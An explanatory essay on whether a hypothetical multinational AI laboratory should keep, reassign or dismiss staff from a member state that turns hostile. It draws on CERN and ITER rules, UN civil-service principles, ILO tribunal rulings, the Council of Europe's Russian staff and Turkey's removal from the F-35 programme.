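# Staff Loyalty and Vetting in a Joint AI Project When a Member State Turns Hostile

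## Who works in a joint project and what vetting is

A joint AI project is a laboratory that several states own, fund and govern together to build and study advanced AI systems. Nobody has set one up yet, though researchers have proposed several designs. It would probably resemble the scientific organisations that states already run together, with a founding treaty, a council of member states, a director-general, a site in one country (the host state) and staff from all the member states. But it would have more to steal. The most valuable thing on the site would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

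A member state of such a body sometimes leaves, is expelled by the others, or attacks one of them. When this happens, its citizens still work at the laboratory and still have working passwords, so the laboratory has to decide what to do with these staff.

Two organisations, CERN and ITER, publish rules detailed enough to show what that decision involves. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. ITER is the experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Neither closely matches a joint AI project on secrecy. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars work for military requirements and requires results to be made generally available, so a disloyal physicist there has little to pass on. ITER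 is somewhat closer because it holds confidential information and operates a nuclear site.

### The four kinds of people

The project's own employees sign a contract with the organisation itself. Under the September 2016 version of CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), most staff members start on a limited-duration contract, which can last up to eight years with renewals, and some then receive an indefinite one. (CERN revised several chapters from January 2023, according to the notice of changes to its *Staff rules and regulations*, so some clauses may now read differently.) These employees are international civil servants, which means they work under the sole authority of the Director-General, owe loyalty to CERN, and may not seek or accept instructions from any government.

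Only CERN can dismiss its employees. The 2016 rules list thirteen ways in which a contract can end, including resignation, misconduct, poor work and the abolition of a post. Neither an employee's nationality nor their home state's withdrawal from CERN is on the list. The rules also cover how to determine the official home station of an employee who is a citizen of a non-member state, so CERN expects to employ some.

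A secondee is a person lent to the project by a government or institute that remains their employer. *ITER Project Associates* (Frentz, 2023) describes how ITER uses this arrangement. The home institute employs the person and pays their salary throughout. ITER has the final say on whom it accepts, directs the work, and may add an allowance of up to €5,000 a month. An assignment normally lasts no more than four years, with a possible extension of two, and it cannot outlive the agreement between ITER and the institute. Each agreement sets its own terms for recalling or replacing the secondee, so a government with influence over the institute can call its people home.

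Secondees to ITER promise not to take instructions from any government about their work there, and the promise still applies after they leave. But one stated aim of the secondment scheme is for members to use what secondees learn to develop fusion on their own territory. An AI project that must protect its model weights could hardly adopt that aim unchanged.

Users are visiting scientists who work at the project while an outside institute employs them. CERN's *Responsibilities of the Home Institution* (2017) describes the declaration that the institute signs for each user. In it, the institute certifies that CERN neither employs the user nor provides social insurance, and that the user has a job with that institute or another, a student place, a grant or a pension. The user then signs a contract of association with CERN, which ends if the institute withdraws its consent, the user loses the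 link with the institute, or the institute's collaboration with CERN ends. CERN can also end the contract early, usually with a month's notice. The end of the contract does not itself end the user's job at home, which the institute controls.

Users matter here because there are so many of them. According to CERN (2017), the laboratory then employed about 3,200 people and hosted roughly 13,000 associates, so a policy for employees alone would have missed four people in five. Associates also have fewer duties under the 2016 rules, which apply the duty of loyalty and the ban on government instructions only to employees. Associates must show reserve and avoid harming CERN, but a user employed by a state institute appears to break no CERN rule by doing what that state asks, as long as this does not harm CERN.

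Contractors work for a firm or institution that has a contract with the project. *Internal Regulations* (Frentz, 2020) defines the term for ITER and allows the Director-General to bar any non-staff person from the site for misconduct or for breaking the site rules. The person's employer then decides whether to dismiss them.

These categories sometimes overlap. ITER's code of conduct, for example, applies to staff members "directly employed or seconded", so some people on loan there count as staff.

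The host state always decides who may live in the country, so a director-general cannot guarantee staff the right to live near their work. CERN's treaty leaves each member's laws on entry and residence untouched. According to CERN's guide for personnel, the Swiss foreign ministry issues a card that lets employees and associates live in Switzerland if they meet certain conditions. The French foreign ministry gives ITER's secondees a special residence card, without diplomatic privileges, and they need no work permit. ITER's contractors have to follow the ordinary French procedures for visas and work permits. The Swiss card lapses soon after the work ends, and the Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *Information note on the continued stay in Switzerland* (2025) gives staff of international organisations two months from the end of their duties.

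### How a member becomes a departing state

| Route | Who sets it off | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | The departing state | At CERN, between 12 and 24 months |
| Expulsion | The other members, by vote | At CERN, only the time it takes to hold the vote |
| Suspension | The other members, if their treaty allows it | Possibly a day |
| Sanctions | Any government or bloc, acting alone | Often none |
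| Armed conflict | Any government | None that anyone can rely on |

A withdrawal from CERN takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so the notice period ranges from about one year to almost two. This gives the other members plenty of warning, but it also lets a state that may already be hostile keep its council seat and its people on the site for a long time. The treaty also ruled out withdrawal for its first seven years, so a new AI project with the same clause could not lose a member this way during that period.

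Expelling a member from CERN takes the votes of two-thirds of all member states, which meant 15 of 22 in 2017. The ground for expulsion is failure to fulfil obligations under the treaty, and it is not obvious that attacking another member would count. The treaty contains no general power to suspend a member, and a state loses its vote only if its arrears exceed what it owed for the current and previous years. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, can suspend members. It suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ended its membership on 16 March.

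Neither sanctions nor war by itself changes a state's membership. Some members may freeze the assets of another member's institutes, or ban exports to them, while that state remains in good standing on the council. CERN's treaty has no article on war, and a member at war stays a member until it gives notice of withdrawal or the others vote it out.

CERN took far longer than the Council of Europe to break with Russia. Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and was linked to it by a cooperation agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice in time, according to a CERN Council statement reprinted by the website voal.ch. The Council chose to let the agreement expire. According to CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, CERN stopped issuing new contracts of association to people at Russian institutes after the Council's decisions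 of March 2022, and existing contracts ended by 30 November 2024, about 33 months after the invasion. A laboratory guarding model weights would have had to decide much sooner who could still access them.

### Vetting, step by step

Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before or during access to protected information. A security clearance is a state's formal decision, after vetting, that the person may see classified information. In a joint project the member states would probably issue the clearances, which raises its own problems. National systems differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

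Vetting starts with a form. The American one, Standard Form 86, covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, property and business abroad, debts and police record, and many sections go back seven or ten years. A knowingly false answer is a crime, so the form can also be used to prosecute applicants who lie on it.

Investigators then compare the answers with records held by police, courts, employers, banks and the intelligence services. If the applicant grew up abroad, many of those records are in the home state, which may refuse to share them or may falsify them if it is hostile. For the more sensitive posts, at least, investigators next interview the applicant, and often colleagues, referees and neighbours. They mainly want to clear up discrepancies and find anything that someone could use to put pressure on the applicant, such as a debt, a secret or a parent living in a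 hostile country.

An official then decides whether to approve the person, refuse, or approve with limits. The decision is about risk, so a person can fail without having done anything wrong. Under American guidelines, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and close relatives abroad are a concern if those ties create a heightened risk of foreign pressure.

After granting a clearance, the authorities review it at fixed intervals or, increasingly, through continuous automated checks, and the holder must report changes such as a marriage or an approach from a foreign official. If a member state turns hostile, the clearances of all its nationals on the project need review at once, though their own conduct has not changed, and a proper review of one person can take months.

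Last comes withdrawal of access. The project cancels the badge and closes the accounts, often provisionally while somebody looks into the case.

Existing joint projects do only a little of this. At ITER, anyone who asks for access to the site may face a background check by the French authorities under the French defence code. ITER's *Rules and regulations* explains that the host state does the checking because the members agreed that ITER would follow French law on protection against malicious acts. The reviewers of the 2020 site rules included people from the Chinese domestic agency, Russia's Kurchatov Institute and Oak Ridge in the United States, so a member that later turned hostile would know the written procedures. Under its 2016 rules, CERN asks newcomers for a medical examination and for proof of family status, nationality and qualifications. The Director-General may request references,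 and personnel must report any criminal conviction more serious than a summary fine. These checks are reasonable for a laboratory that publishes everything, but they would be weak for one that keeps some of its work secret.

### Losing access and losing a job

Access is a permission that the project can withdraw in minutes, whereas employment is a contract with grounds for dismissal, notice periods and usually a right to complain to a court (for employees of international organisations, an administrative tribunal). People tend to confuse the two, and much of the argument about hostile-state nationals is easier to follow once they are distinguished.

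If ITER's Director-General bars a secondee from the site, the secondee still has an employer and a salary. CERN can put an employee who is under investigation on compulsory paid leave. Its Director-General may also move a staff member to other functions if the organisation needs it, as long as the move is not a demotion, and may put a dismissed employee on paid leave during the notice period. For staff past probation, that period is three months on a limited-duration contract and at least six on an indefinite one. So a project that fears a leak can shut someone out immediately and decide later whether to end their employment, at the cost of some months' salary.

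Losing the job itself is far worse for the person. They lose their pay and then their residence card, and according to CERN (2026) a former employee has 30 days to apply to stay in the health scheme.

The separation works less well where everything is secret. If every post in an AI laboratory needs a clearance, an employee who loses it cannot move to another post, and the contract may well make the clearance a condition of the job. CERN's 2016 rules do not mention that situation. Neither measure removes what the person already knows. CERN's former personnel must refrain from harming the organisation after they leave, with no time limit, but CERN has few means of enforcing this against somebody who has gone home to a hostile state.

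### Four answers

When a member turns hostile, the laboratory can do one of four things with that state's nationals:

- It can keep them all, on the ground that they owe their loyalty to the project and have given it no reason for doubt.
- It can remove them all, on the ground that any of them might leak and the damage would be irreversible.
- It can cut its ties with the departing state's institutes and keep the people who have, or can find, an employer elsewhere.
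- It can judge each person separately, by ties, conduct, exposure to pressure and access.

The choice depends largely on disputed facts. Removing all of the hostile state's citizens makes most sense if nationality predicts who leaks, or if nobody can tell risky staff from safe ones. Judging each person requires a body that the remaining members trust and that can vet staff after their home state stops answering questions. Keeping them all is safe only to the extent that they can refuse a government that can reach their families. Staff may also have contract and residence rights that rule out some of these options, and the project may be unable to replace the people it excludes.

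## The case for keeping staff whatever their nationality

The argument for keeping everyone is that staff work for the laboratory, not for their governments. An engineer from the hostile state draws a salary from the laboratory, has promised to serve it alone and takes orders from its director-general. A dispute between that engineer's government and the other members therefore gives the laboratory no grounds to act against the engineer. It can still discipline staff for misconduct, but not for their nationality.

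The best-known defence of this view is *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture Hammarskjöld (1961) gave at Oxford while he was Secretary-General of the United Nations. He was responding to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had told an American columnist that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. The remark also concerned Hammarskjöld personally, since the Soviet government was then accusing him of bias over the UN's operation in the Congo. He thought that if Khrushchev was right, the idea of a permanent international staff was mistaken.

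He accepted that international officials may have sympathies, interests and ideals like anyone else, but said they have to know them well enough to keep them out of their official acts, as a judge does. At a press conference two weeks later he conceded that perhaps nobody is neutral, but said that a person of integrity can still act neutrally. On this account a laboratory needs to know how its Russian or American staff behave at work, not whether they love their country.

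### From the League of Nations to the present rules

The idea that international officials should serve their organisation rather than their own country was new in 1919. The British official Maurice Hankey drew up the first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. He proposed nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns running the Council's business. Earlier international bureaux had also relied on officials on loan from governments. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, built a single staff instead. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, said that its officials "are no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" while they hold the post. The League's staff regulations then forbade them to seek or receive instructions from any government.

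None of this was in the League's founding treaty. Hammarskjöld thought the UN's founders wrote the rule into the Charter because the conduct of German and Italian fascists had shown how national pressure could wear away loyalty to the League. Under Article 100, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state promises to respect their independence and not to try to influence them. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the article together, and the other states accepted it unanimously. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main test for hiring, with due regard to recruiting as widely as possible across the world. Hammarskjöld stressed that recruiting widely never meant staff should represent their countries.

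In 1945 the commission that prepared the UN's first session considered a proposal that the UN hire people only with their own government's consent. Its sponsor argued that governments would otherwise lack confidence in the staff. Most states voted it down because it would have given governments power over appointments. The same proposal would probably come up in a joint AI project, and accepting it would weaken the case for keeping all staff. A state that can veto the hiring of its own citizens can block all but those it trusts, and the other members would have good reason to worry about those employees if that state turned hostile.

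New UN staff sign a declaration of office, the modern form of the oath. According to UN Today's *Independence and impartiality of international civil servants*, they promise to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience". The rest of the declaration closely follows the League's old regulations, with staff promising to act with only the UN's interests in view and to take no instructions from governments.

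More detailed rules come from the International Civil Service Commission, which oversees pay and conditions across the UN system. It adopted a new version of its Standards of Conduct in 2025 and sent it to the General Assembly for approval. The text, reproduced in the International Training Centre of the ILO's *Human Resources questions* (2025), says that international civil servants "are not, in any sense, representatives of Governments". This applies to secondees too. Staff may keep their political views and national perspectives, but they must be careful about airing them and consider how their conduct looks to others. UN Today's *What the ICSC Standards of Conduct mean for you* points out that the Standards are unusual in covering both the loyalty of staff and the duty of member states not to interfere with it.

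The treaties of two technical organisations contain similar clauses. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, forbids staff to take outside instructions and commits member states not to influence them. Unlike Article 100, it also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise forbids inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to take outside instructions.

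### What the tribunal did when governments objected

Staff of both organisations can take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in Geneva. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a Leiden doctoral thesis, collects many of the cases in which a government wanted a staff member removed.

One of them concerned a Romanian named Rosescu, whose contract at the IAEA was due to end in 1978. (Tavadian names the employer as UNESCO.) The personnel director told Romania's representative that the organisation meant to extend the contract by five years. The Romanian authorities asked it not to, the Director-General complied, and Rosescu lost his job. In Judgment 431, of 1980, the tribunal found for him. It accepted that a director-general may consult a member state about such a decision and give way if the state has sound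 reasons, and that an organisation has an interest in good relations with all its members. But it held that a director-general may not drop someone merely to please a government, and that Romania had given no convincing reason.

The IAEA lost a related case in 1998. It had required candidates for a post to have their government's endorsement, and rejected a Pakistani employee who could not get it. According to Tavadian, the tribunal held that letting a member state veto an appointment amounts to taking instructions from outside the organization.

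In both cases the objection, or the refusal to help, came from the employee's own government. If a member of a joint AI project turned hostile, the demand for removal would come from the other members, who pay for the laboratory and sit on its council. Article 100 treats the two alike, since it covers instructions from any government. But a council decision is harder to call outside interference, because the council is part of the organisation.

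The closest ruling on that point concerns José Bustani, a Brazilian who was the OPCW's first Director-General. As the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* recounts, the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000 for a second term ending in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then secured a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The only reason stated in the decision was a lack of confidence in him.

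The OPCW told the tribunal that dismissing Bustani was a political decision by its highest body and beyond a court's reach. The tribunal disagreed, holding in 2003 that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the member states make it themselves for political reasons. It called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for the staff and for the proper functioning of their organisations. If member states could end an appointment whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to pressure and to every political change. The tribunal allowed dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had been given no such procedure.

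Nationality played no part in the Bustani case, since the American complaints were about his management. The tribunal also saw his fixed term as a protection of his office. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply to a council that voted to dismiss all the citizens of one state without examining any of them, since that council would have even less to say about individual conduct than the OPCW's members did.

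The tribunal's remedy protects staff less than its reasoning suggests. Bustani did not ask for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. The states that wanted him removed had succeeded fifteen months before the judgment. A laboratory worried about the security of its model weights might dismiss fifty people unlawfully and accept the compensation as a small cost.

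The rulings also do not oblige an organisation to ignore what governments know. Hammarskjöld described how the UN handled such information after the United States began investigating the loyalty of American UN staff in 1952. The UN had no investigators of its own, so it accepted information from governments about whether people were suitable. It dismissed some of the Americans, but it later refused to dismiss anyone on a government's mere suspicion, or on a conclusion drawn from evidence that the Secretary-General was not allowed to see. Hammarskjöld thought that doing so would have meant taking instructions from a government. A joint AI project could adopt the same rule, but it would need member states willing to show their evidence to a director-general from another country, which intelligence services are often reluctant to do.

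### Why dropping people might make them less loyal

The independence rule also has a practical purpose. Tavadian argues that staff who do not feel protected by their organisation will be tempted to serve their government, even when this harms the organisation or its other members. Some will feel they owe their government for helping them get the job. Others will fear that their government can block their careers.

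A policy of automatic removal would increase the temptation to leak among citizens of any state that looked likely to leave. People who expect to lose their job and then their residence card will probably need work at home, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who can provide it. Their knowledge of the laboratory is the most valuable thing they could offer those officials. Under withdrawal rules like CERN's, they would also have plenty of time to prepare. Staff who know the laboratory will keep them have a career there to lose by leaking, and they need their government's goodwill less.

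This is plausible, but neither Tavadian nor Hammarskjöld measured it. Court judgments show organisations giving way to governments and then losing the case, but rarely how the remaining staff behaved afterwards. The argument also works best for people who have a real choice. A secure contract in Geneva may outweigh the offer of a good post at home, but it does little for somebody whose parents live under a government prepared to arrest them.

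The independence argument works least well for people on loan. The 1945 commission concluded that officials could not be expected "fully to subordinate" national interests to international ones if their future depended on a national administration. Hammarskjöld was glad to have some secondees, but thought that filling more than about a third of the Secretariat with short-term officials would put it under serious strain. By that standard, CERN's thousands of associates would put it under serious strain too. Most of the argument therefore applies only to a joint project's own employees. A project that wanted to rely on it would have to employ its staff directly, on long contracts, and have few secondees and users.

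### A rule written for secretariats

The main objection is that all these rules were written for offices that run meetings, draft reports and carry out resolutions. A League committee wanted the Secretariat to collate documents and prepare decisions without suggesting what the decisions should be. Hammarskjöld's UN did far more than that, but the danger he had in mind was still bias, meaning an official favouring one side in a dispute. Member states can see bias in a slanted report or a badly run mission, then complain and have it put right.

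Copying model weights is different because the laboratory still has its own copy and may not notice that another exists. Once a hostile government has the file, nobody can get it back. Hammarskjöld's safeguard was that officials should keep *themselves* "under the strictest observation", which a security officer cannot check. His comparison with judges also does not hold here, because judges usually have to give reasons that a higher court can review.

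The objection is a little too sweeping, since the IAEA and the OPCW have independent staff and also hold secrets. The OPCW's staff regulations require appeals to the tribunal to respect the organisation's rules on confidential information. But these organisations mostly hold information about their members' plants, and each inspector probably knows only part of it. One file leaked from an AI laboratory could give away most of what the members had paid for.

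Under Article 100, staff promise to take no instructions and member states promise not to give any. A state that withdraws is no longer bound by its promise, and a hostile state that remains a member may break it. Staff from that state are still bound by theirs, but their government is now free to put pressure on them. It is also unclear whether a state's citizens keep their right to work for an organisation that the state has left, a question that came before the Council of Europe's tribunal.

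Supporters of keeping everyone reply that the laboratory can limit what people see without dismissing them. Hammarskjöld accepted something close to this when he said that the UN should, as far as possible, avoid giving secondees assignments in which their status and nationality might embarrass them or others. Standard IAEA inspection agreements go further and allow a state to reject an inspector the agency proposes, but that inspector still works for the IAEA and can inspect elsewhere. An AI laboratory could likewise move the hostile state's citizens from work with access to the weights to work it intends to publish, at the same pay and grade.

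This makes the position much easier to defend, but it gives up part of the original claim, because nationality still affects which job people have, though not whether they have one. Moving somebody can also be unlawful. Tavadian reports that in 2014 the tribunal criticised the IAEA for transferring an employee away from its work on Iran after Iranian officials complained about him. The agency had not investigated whether the complaints were true, and the transfer could look like a response to Iranian pressure. A laboratory would be in a stronger position if it had written its access rules before any crisis and applied them by its own decision, not at a particular member's demand.

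Restricted staff may also end up with nothing to do. In another case that Tavadian describes, a UN manager took away an employee's work, moved her desk to an empty building far from her team and cancelled her logins. This went on for 17 months, until a UN tribunal awarded her compensation. The manager was retaliating after she refused instructions that seemed unlawful, and her nationality was not a factor. But a well-meaning security officer could do much the same to a hostile state's citizens, and Tavadian warns that neglected staff tend to turn to their own government for help. How well restricting staff works depends on how much useful work a laboratory has that does not involve its secrets, and a laboratory where every post needs a clearance may have very little.

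## The case for removing the hostile state's nationals

Supporters of exclusion by nationality would dismiss every citizen of the hostile state without examining any of them, rather than keep some on the payroll with no work to do. They can hold this view without believing that most of these people are disloyal. If the laboratory dismisses a loyal engineer, the engineer loses a job and the laboratory pays some compensation, but if it keeps a disloyal one, the members could permanently lose control of the model weights.

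Exclusion is also quick, because the personnel office already knows who holds which passport. Latvia's National Security Law bars Russian and Belarusian citizens from working at critical infrastructure sites if the job gives them access to information or equipment that the site depends on, according to The Baltic Times' *Stradins Hospital terminates employment of ten Russian and Belarusian citizens* (2026). Meduza's *A new law in Latvia is forcing Russian and Belarusian workers out* (2026) reports that a regional hospital in Daugavpils dismissed 49 people, and that a source told the outlet Chaika the hospital did all the paperwork in a single day. Riga Children's Hospital took longer because it still had to work out which of its Russian and Belarusian staff met the criteria. Even under this law, an employer may have to review each post, but it can do so without investigating the employee's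 background.

A nationality rule avoids the problem Hammarskjöld had when governments wanted him to dismiss people on evidence he could not see. No intelligence service has to reveal a source, and the director-general does not have to accuse anybody. People who lose their jobs this way can also tell their next employer that nobody suspected them of anything.

The laboratory also needs no records from the departing state, except to identify any staff who hold a second citizenship that the laboratory does not know about. A hostile government has no reason to disclose this.

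Finally, exclusion reassures the remaining members, who may hold back money and information if they think an enemy's citizens can see what they send. This argument works even if the fear is mistaken, so it is hard to rebut. It is also hard to limit, because a council could use it against the citizens of any state the others came to dislike.

### What Council of Europe members demanded

Governments and parliamentarians made several of these arguments after the Council of Europe ended Russia's membership in March 2022. About 80 Russians still worked there that summer. In Written Declaration 743, *Follow-up to the expulsion of the Russian Federation* (Mezentseva, Åberg and colleagues, 2022), signed on 1 July, 31 members of its Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, urged the organisation's leaders to "terminate all such contracts".

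The signatories spoke only for themselves, and the Assembly took no position. Thirteen signatories were Ukrainian, eleven came from Poland and the Baltic states, and none came from France, the host state.

The argument for removal began with a "well-established rule that only citizens of member States may be employed". An organisation with such a rule does not have to show that the people it dismisses under it are dangerous. But the rule depends on membership, not hostility, so an AI laboratory that copied it would have to dismiss the citizens of a state that left on friendly terms, and could not use it to dismiss those of a hostile state that stayed.

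Latvia's foreign minister, Edgars Rinkēvičs, relied on a weaker version when he met the Council's Secretary General in March 2023. He called the situation unacceptable because, under the updated staff regulations, the Secretary General "may terminate employment" when a staff member's state ceases to be a member, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). The wording permits dismissal but does not require it. Rinkēvičs repeated the demand on 25 May, a week after Latvia took the chair of the Committee of Ministers, the governments' decision-making body, according to a second ministry release (2023).

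The signatories also argued that keeping the Russians put at risk the "climate of trust" between the organisation and its members, above all those that were "direct victims of the Russian aggression". They added that at least 20 of the Russians took part in or were responsible for policy decisions, which created a potential conflict of interest. They did not accuse any of the 80 of wrongdoing.

Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, made the security argument more directly in a March 2023 letter, calling it "unacceptable that Russian citizens continue to work in the Council of Europe" and warning of "external pressure being exerted upon staff members", according to Ukrinform's *Russians must be fired from CoE positions*. Pollez's AFP report, *Council of Europe under scrutiny over remaining Russian staffers*, quotes Ukraine's deputy representative, Viktor Nikitiuk, as saying that their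 presence "undermines the security and the credibility" of the institution. An anonymous diplomat told Pollez that the Russians still had access to documents and discussions, and that "you never know when the backdoor will be open".

One case that month helped the supporters of removal. The German newspaper Bild reported that the head of the Council's anti-money-laundering body was the son of a general in Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the Council moved him to another post. Neither Ukrinform nor Pollez reported that he had passed on any information. But he had kept a sensitive job for a year after Russia's expulsion, and the Council seems to have moved him only when newspapers took an interest. A nationality rule would have removed him even if no one had known who his father was.

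The same episode exposed a weakness in judging people by their passports. Some of the Russian staff had become French citizens after years in France, and several sources told Pollez that the Council could solve its problem by counting them in France's staff quota. That would not have changed their relatives, their knowledge or any exposure to pressure. A stricter rule could also cover former and second citizenships, but it would exclude citizens of members in good standing, whose governments might object.

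The Council let the Russians' fixed-term contracts lapse but kept the permanent staff because it feared lawsuits. This was not what Latvia, Estonia and Ukraine had asked for. Meanwhile, the member states asked the Secretary General for a risk analysis of every Russian employee.

### How the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme

The clearest recent example of removing a partner's people from a secret project is Turkey's removal from the F-35, an American stealth fighter that several countries pay for and build together. Turkey joined the programme in 1999 and planned to buy 100 aircraft, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. It had invested $1.25 billion by 2019, according to The War Zone's *Here's The Pentagon's Roadmap For Booting Turkey Out Of The F-35 Program* (2019). Turkish companies made 937 of the aircraft's parts and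 were the only suppliers of about 400 of them.

In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for an estimated $2.5 billion. American officials feared that if Turkey operated the S-400 close to the F-35, Russian technicians could learn how to detect and track the aircraft. Turkey said it needed air defences urgently and that Washington had denied it Patriot missiles. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ellen Lord, said the United States had been negotiating a Patriot sale since 2009, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019).

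On 6 June 2019 Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that Turkey would not receive the F-35 if it accepted the S-400. He had recently learned that Turkish operators were already training on the system in Russia. He attached a timetable:

- Turkey would miss a meeting of the programme's chief executives on 12 June, and the other partners would update its governing documents without Turkish input.
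- No new Turkish students would come for training, and all those already in the United States would leave by 31 July.
- By the same date the Pentagon would cancel the travel orders and access cards of the Turkish officers at the Joint Program Office near Washington, which runs the programme, and bar them from its premises.
- Turkish companies would get no new work and would lose their existing contracts as other suppliers became ready.

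At a press conference the next day, Lord said that "none of the steps we are taking are irreversible". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Turkey* reported that she wanted to let students already in training continue, to be "respectful". Of the 42 Turkish pilots and maintainers training at two air force bases, 28 would finish by the deadline, according to Defense News' *Here's why training for Turkish F-35 maintainers will proceed* (2019). The other 14 would go home before completing their courses.

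One commander, Brigadier General Todd Canterbury, moved faster. On 7 June he barred the Turkish trainees at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where he ran the training wing, from the flight line. The order affected six pilots and 20 maintainers, according to CNN (2019). They could still use the rest of the base. Accounts of his reasons differ. Defense News, citing Foreign Policy, attributed the decision to the pilots' access to sensitive information. A defence official told CNN that the concern was safety, because the dispute might distract the pilots, and compared the measure to grounding an American pilot during a divorce. The official said there was no evidence that the Turks posed a threat or would be unable to concentrate.

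Turkish maintainers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida continued training and were due to graduate on 24 and 27 July. A spokeswoman said that they saw only unclassified or "for official use only" material and worked on training devices, not real aircraft. Access explains the difference in treatment better than trade does, because Canterbury had also stopped the 20 maintainers at Luke. Reports at the time often described the difference as one between pilots and maintainers, and Shanahan said that the Pentagon had not suspended any maintenance activity. Regardless of access, all the Turkish personnel had to leave by the same date.

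The first S-400 parts reached Turkey on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) gave one reason, that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform", and did not mention the conduct of Turkish personnel. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration kicks Turkish pilots out after removing Turkey* (2019), Lord said that "roughly 20 Turkish personnel" would lose access to the Joint Program Office and that officials were notifying the pilots and maintainers as she spoke. The Marine Corps Times reported that officials would not say whether any of those told to leave had asked for asylum.

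The deadline for everyone to leave was 55 days after Shanahan's letter, whereas CERN took 33 months to end its last contracts with people at Russian institutes. Replacing the Turkish factories was slower and more expensive than removing people. Lord expected it to take until March 2020 and to cost $500–600 million in one-off engineering work, while Turkey would lose about $9 billion over the life of the programme.

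The Pentagon could give the Turks almost eight weeks to leave because, by its own account, they had little to take. "The Turks have no critical documentation that we are concerned about", Lord said, explaining that the Americans controlled what left their computers. She had an interest in sounding calm, and outsiders could not check the claim. If she was right, years of deciding what to share with partners did more to protect the information than sending people home did. A laboratory that gave all members' researchers the same access would lack that protection, and could not safely leave people logged in for weeks after telling them to leave.

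### Turkey's protest and the long road back

In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the removal "unilateral" and without "any legitimate justification", and dismissed the claim that the S-400 endangered the F-35 as baseless. It said that Washington had never answered its proposal for a working group with NATO to examine the risk. Lord had already said in June that "we are not going to discuss technical mitigations to the S-400", according to Baldor's *U.S. orders end to Turkey's involvement in F-35 program* for the Associated Press. The ministry complained on behalf of the state and did not mention the pilots, maintainers and officers who had to leave.

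More than seven years later, Turkey is still outside the F-35 programme. Congress banned transfers of the aircraft to Turkey in December 2019, the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency a year later, and Turkey's exclusion became formal in April 2021. President Trump said in Ankara on 7 July 2026 that he would lift the sanctions and consider selling Turkey the aircraft (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Two weeks later the State Department told Congress that Turkey had not met the legal conditions for a sale. The sanctions were still in place in early October (News, 2026, *Trump praises Turkish President Erdoğan when pressed on delay in lifting sanctions*).

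On 1 December 2026 Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and that "we're going to get Türkiye the F-35s", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s*. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and the secretary of state would first have to verify the transfer. American law requires them to certify that Turkey no longer possesses the systems or any associated equipment, materials or personnel. Neither government has named a country that will take the S-400s, and lifting the sanctions on Turkey also needs Congress's approval.

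Even if Turkey bought the jets, it would need a separate agreement to rejoin the programme, according to Bianet. UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* (2026) reports that Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, has asked for both readmission and the original 100 aircraft, and hopes to settle the dispute by the end of 2026. Lord's steps were reversible in principle, but nobody has reversed them yet. If an AI laboratory sent a researcher home temporarily, that person could well have found another career by the time the governments reconciled.

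### Why the Pentagon could send people home so easily

The Turkish pilots, maintainers and officers served in Turkey's armed forces, which had lent them to the F-35 programme. When the United States cancelled their cards and orders, they lost their assignments but kept their jobs. They had no contract with the programme, so the Pentagon did not need grounds for dismissal. Any complaint had to come from the Turkish government, and Washington could ignore it.

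The United States also owned the bases, issued the access cards, decided who could stay in the country and had custody of the aircraft, including those that Turkey formally owned. It did not need a two-thirds vote, as CERN's members would to expel a member state. A joint AI project would probably divide these powers among a director-general, a council and a host state, and any of the three might hesitate.

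An AI project could send its secondees and users home in much the same way, but its own employees would have no other employer to return to. The project could cancel their access cards as quickly as the Pentagon did, but it would still need lawful grounds to dismiss them. Neither CERN's 2016 rules nor the Bustani ruling suggests that their nationality would be enough.

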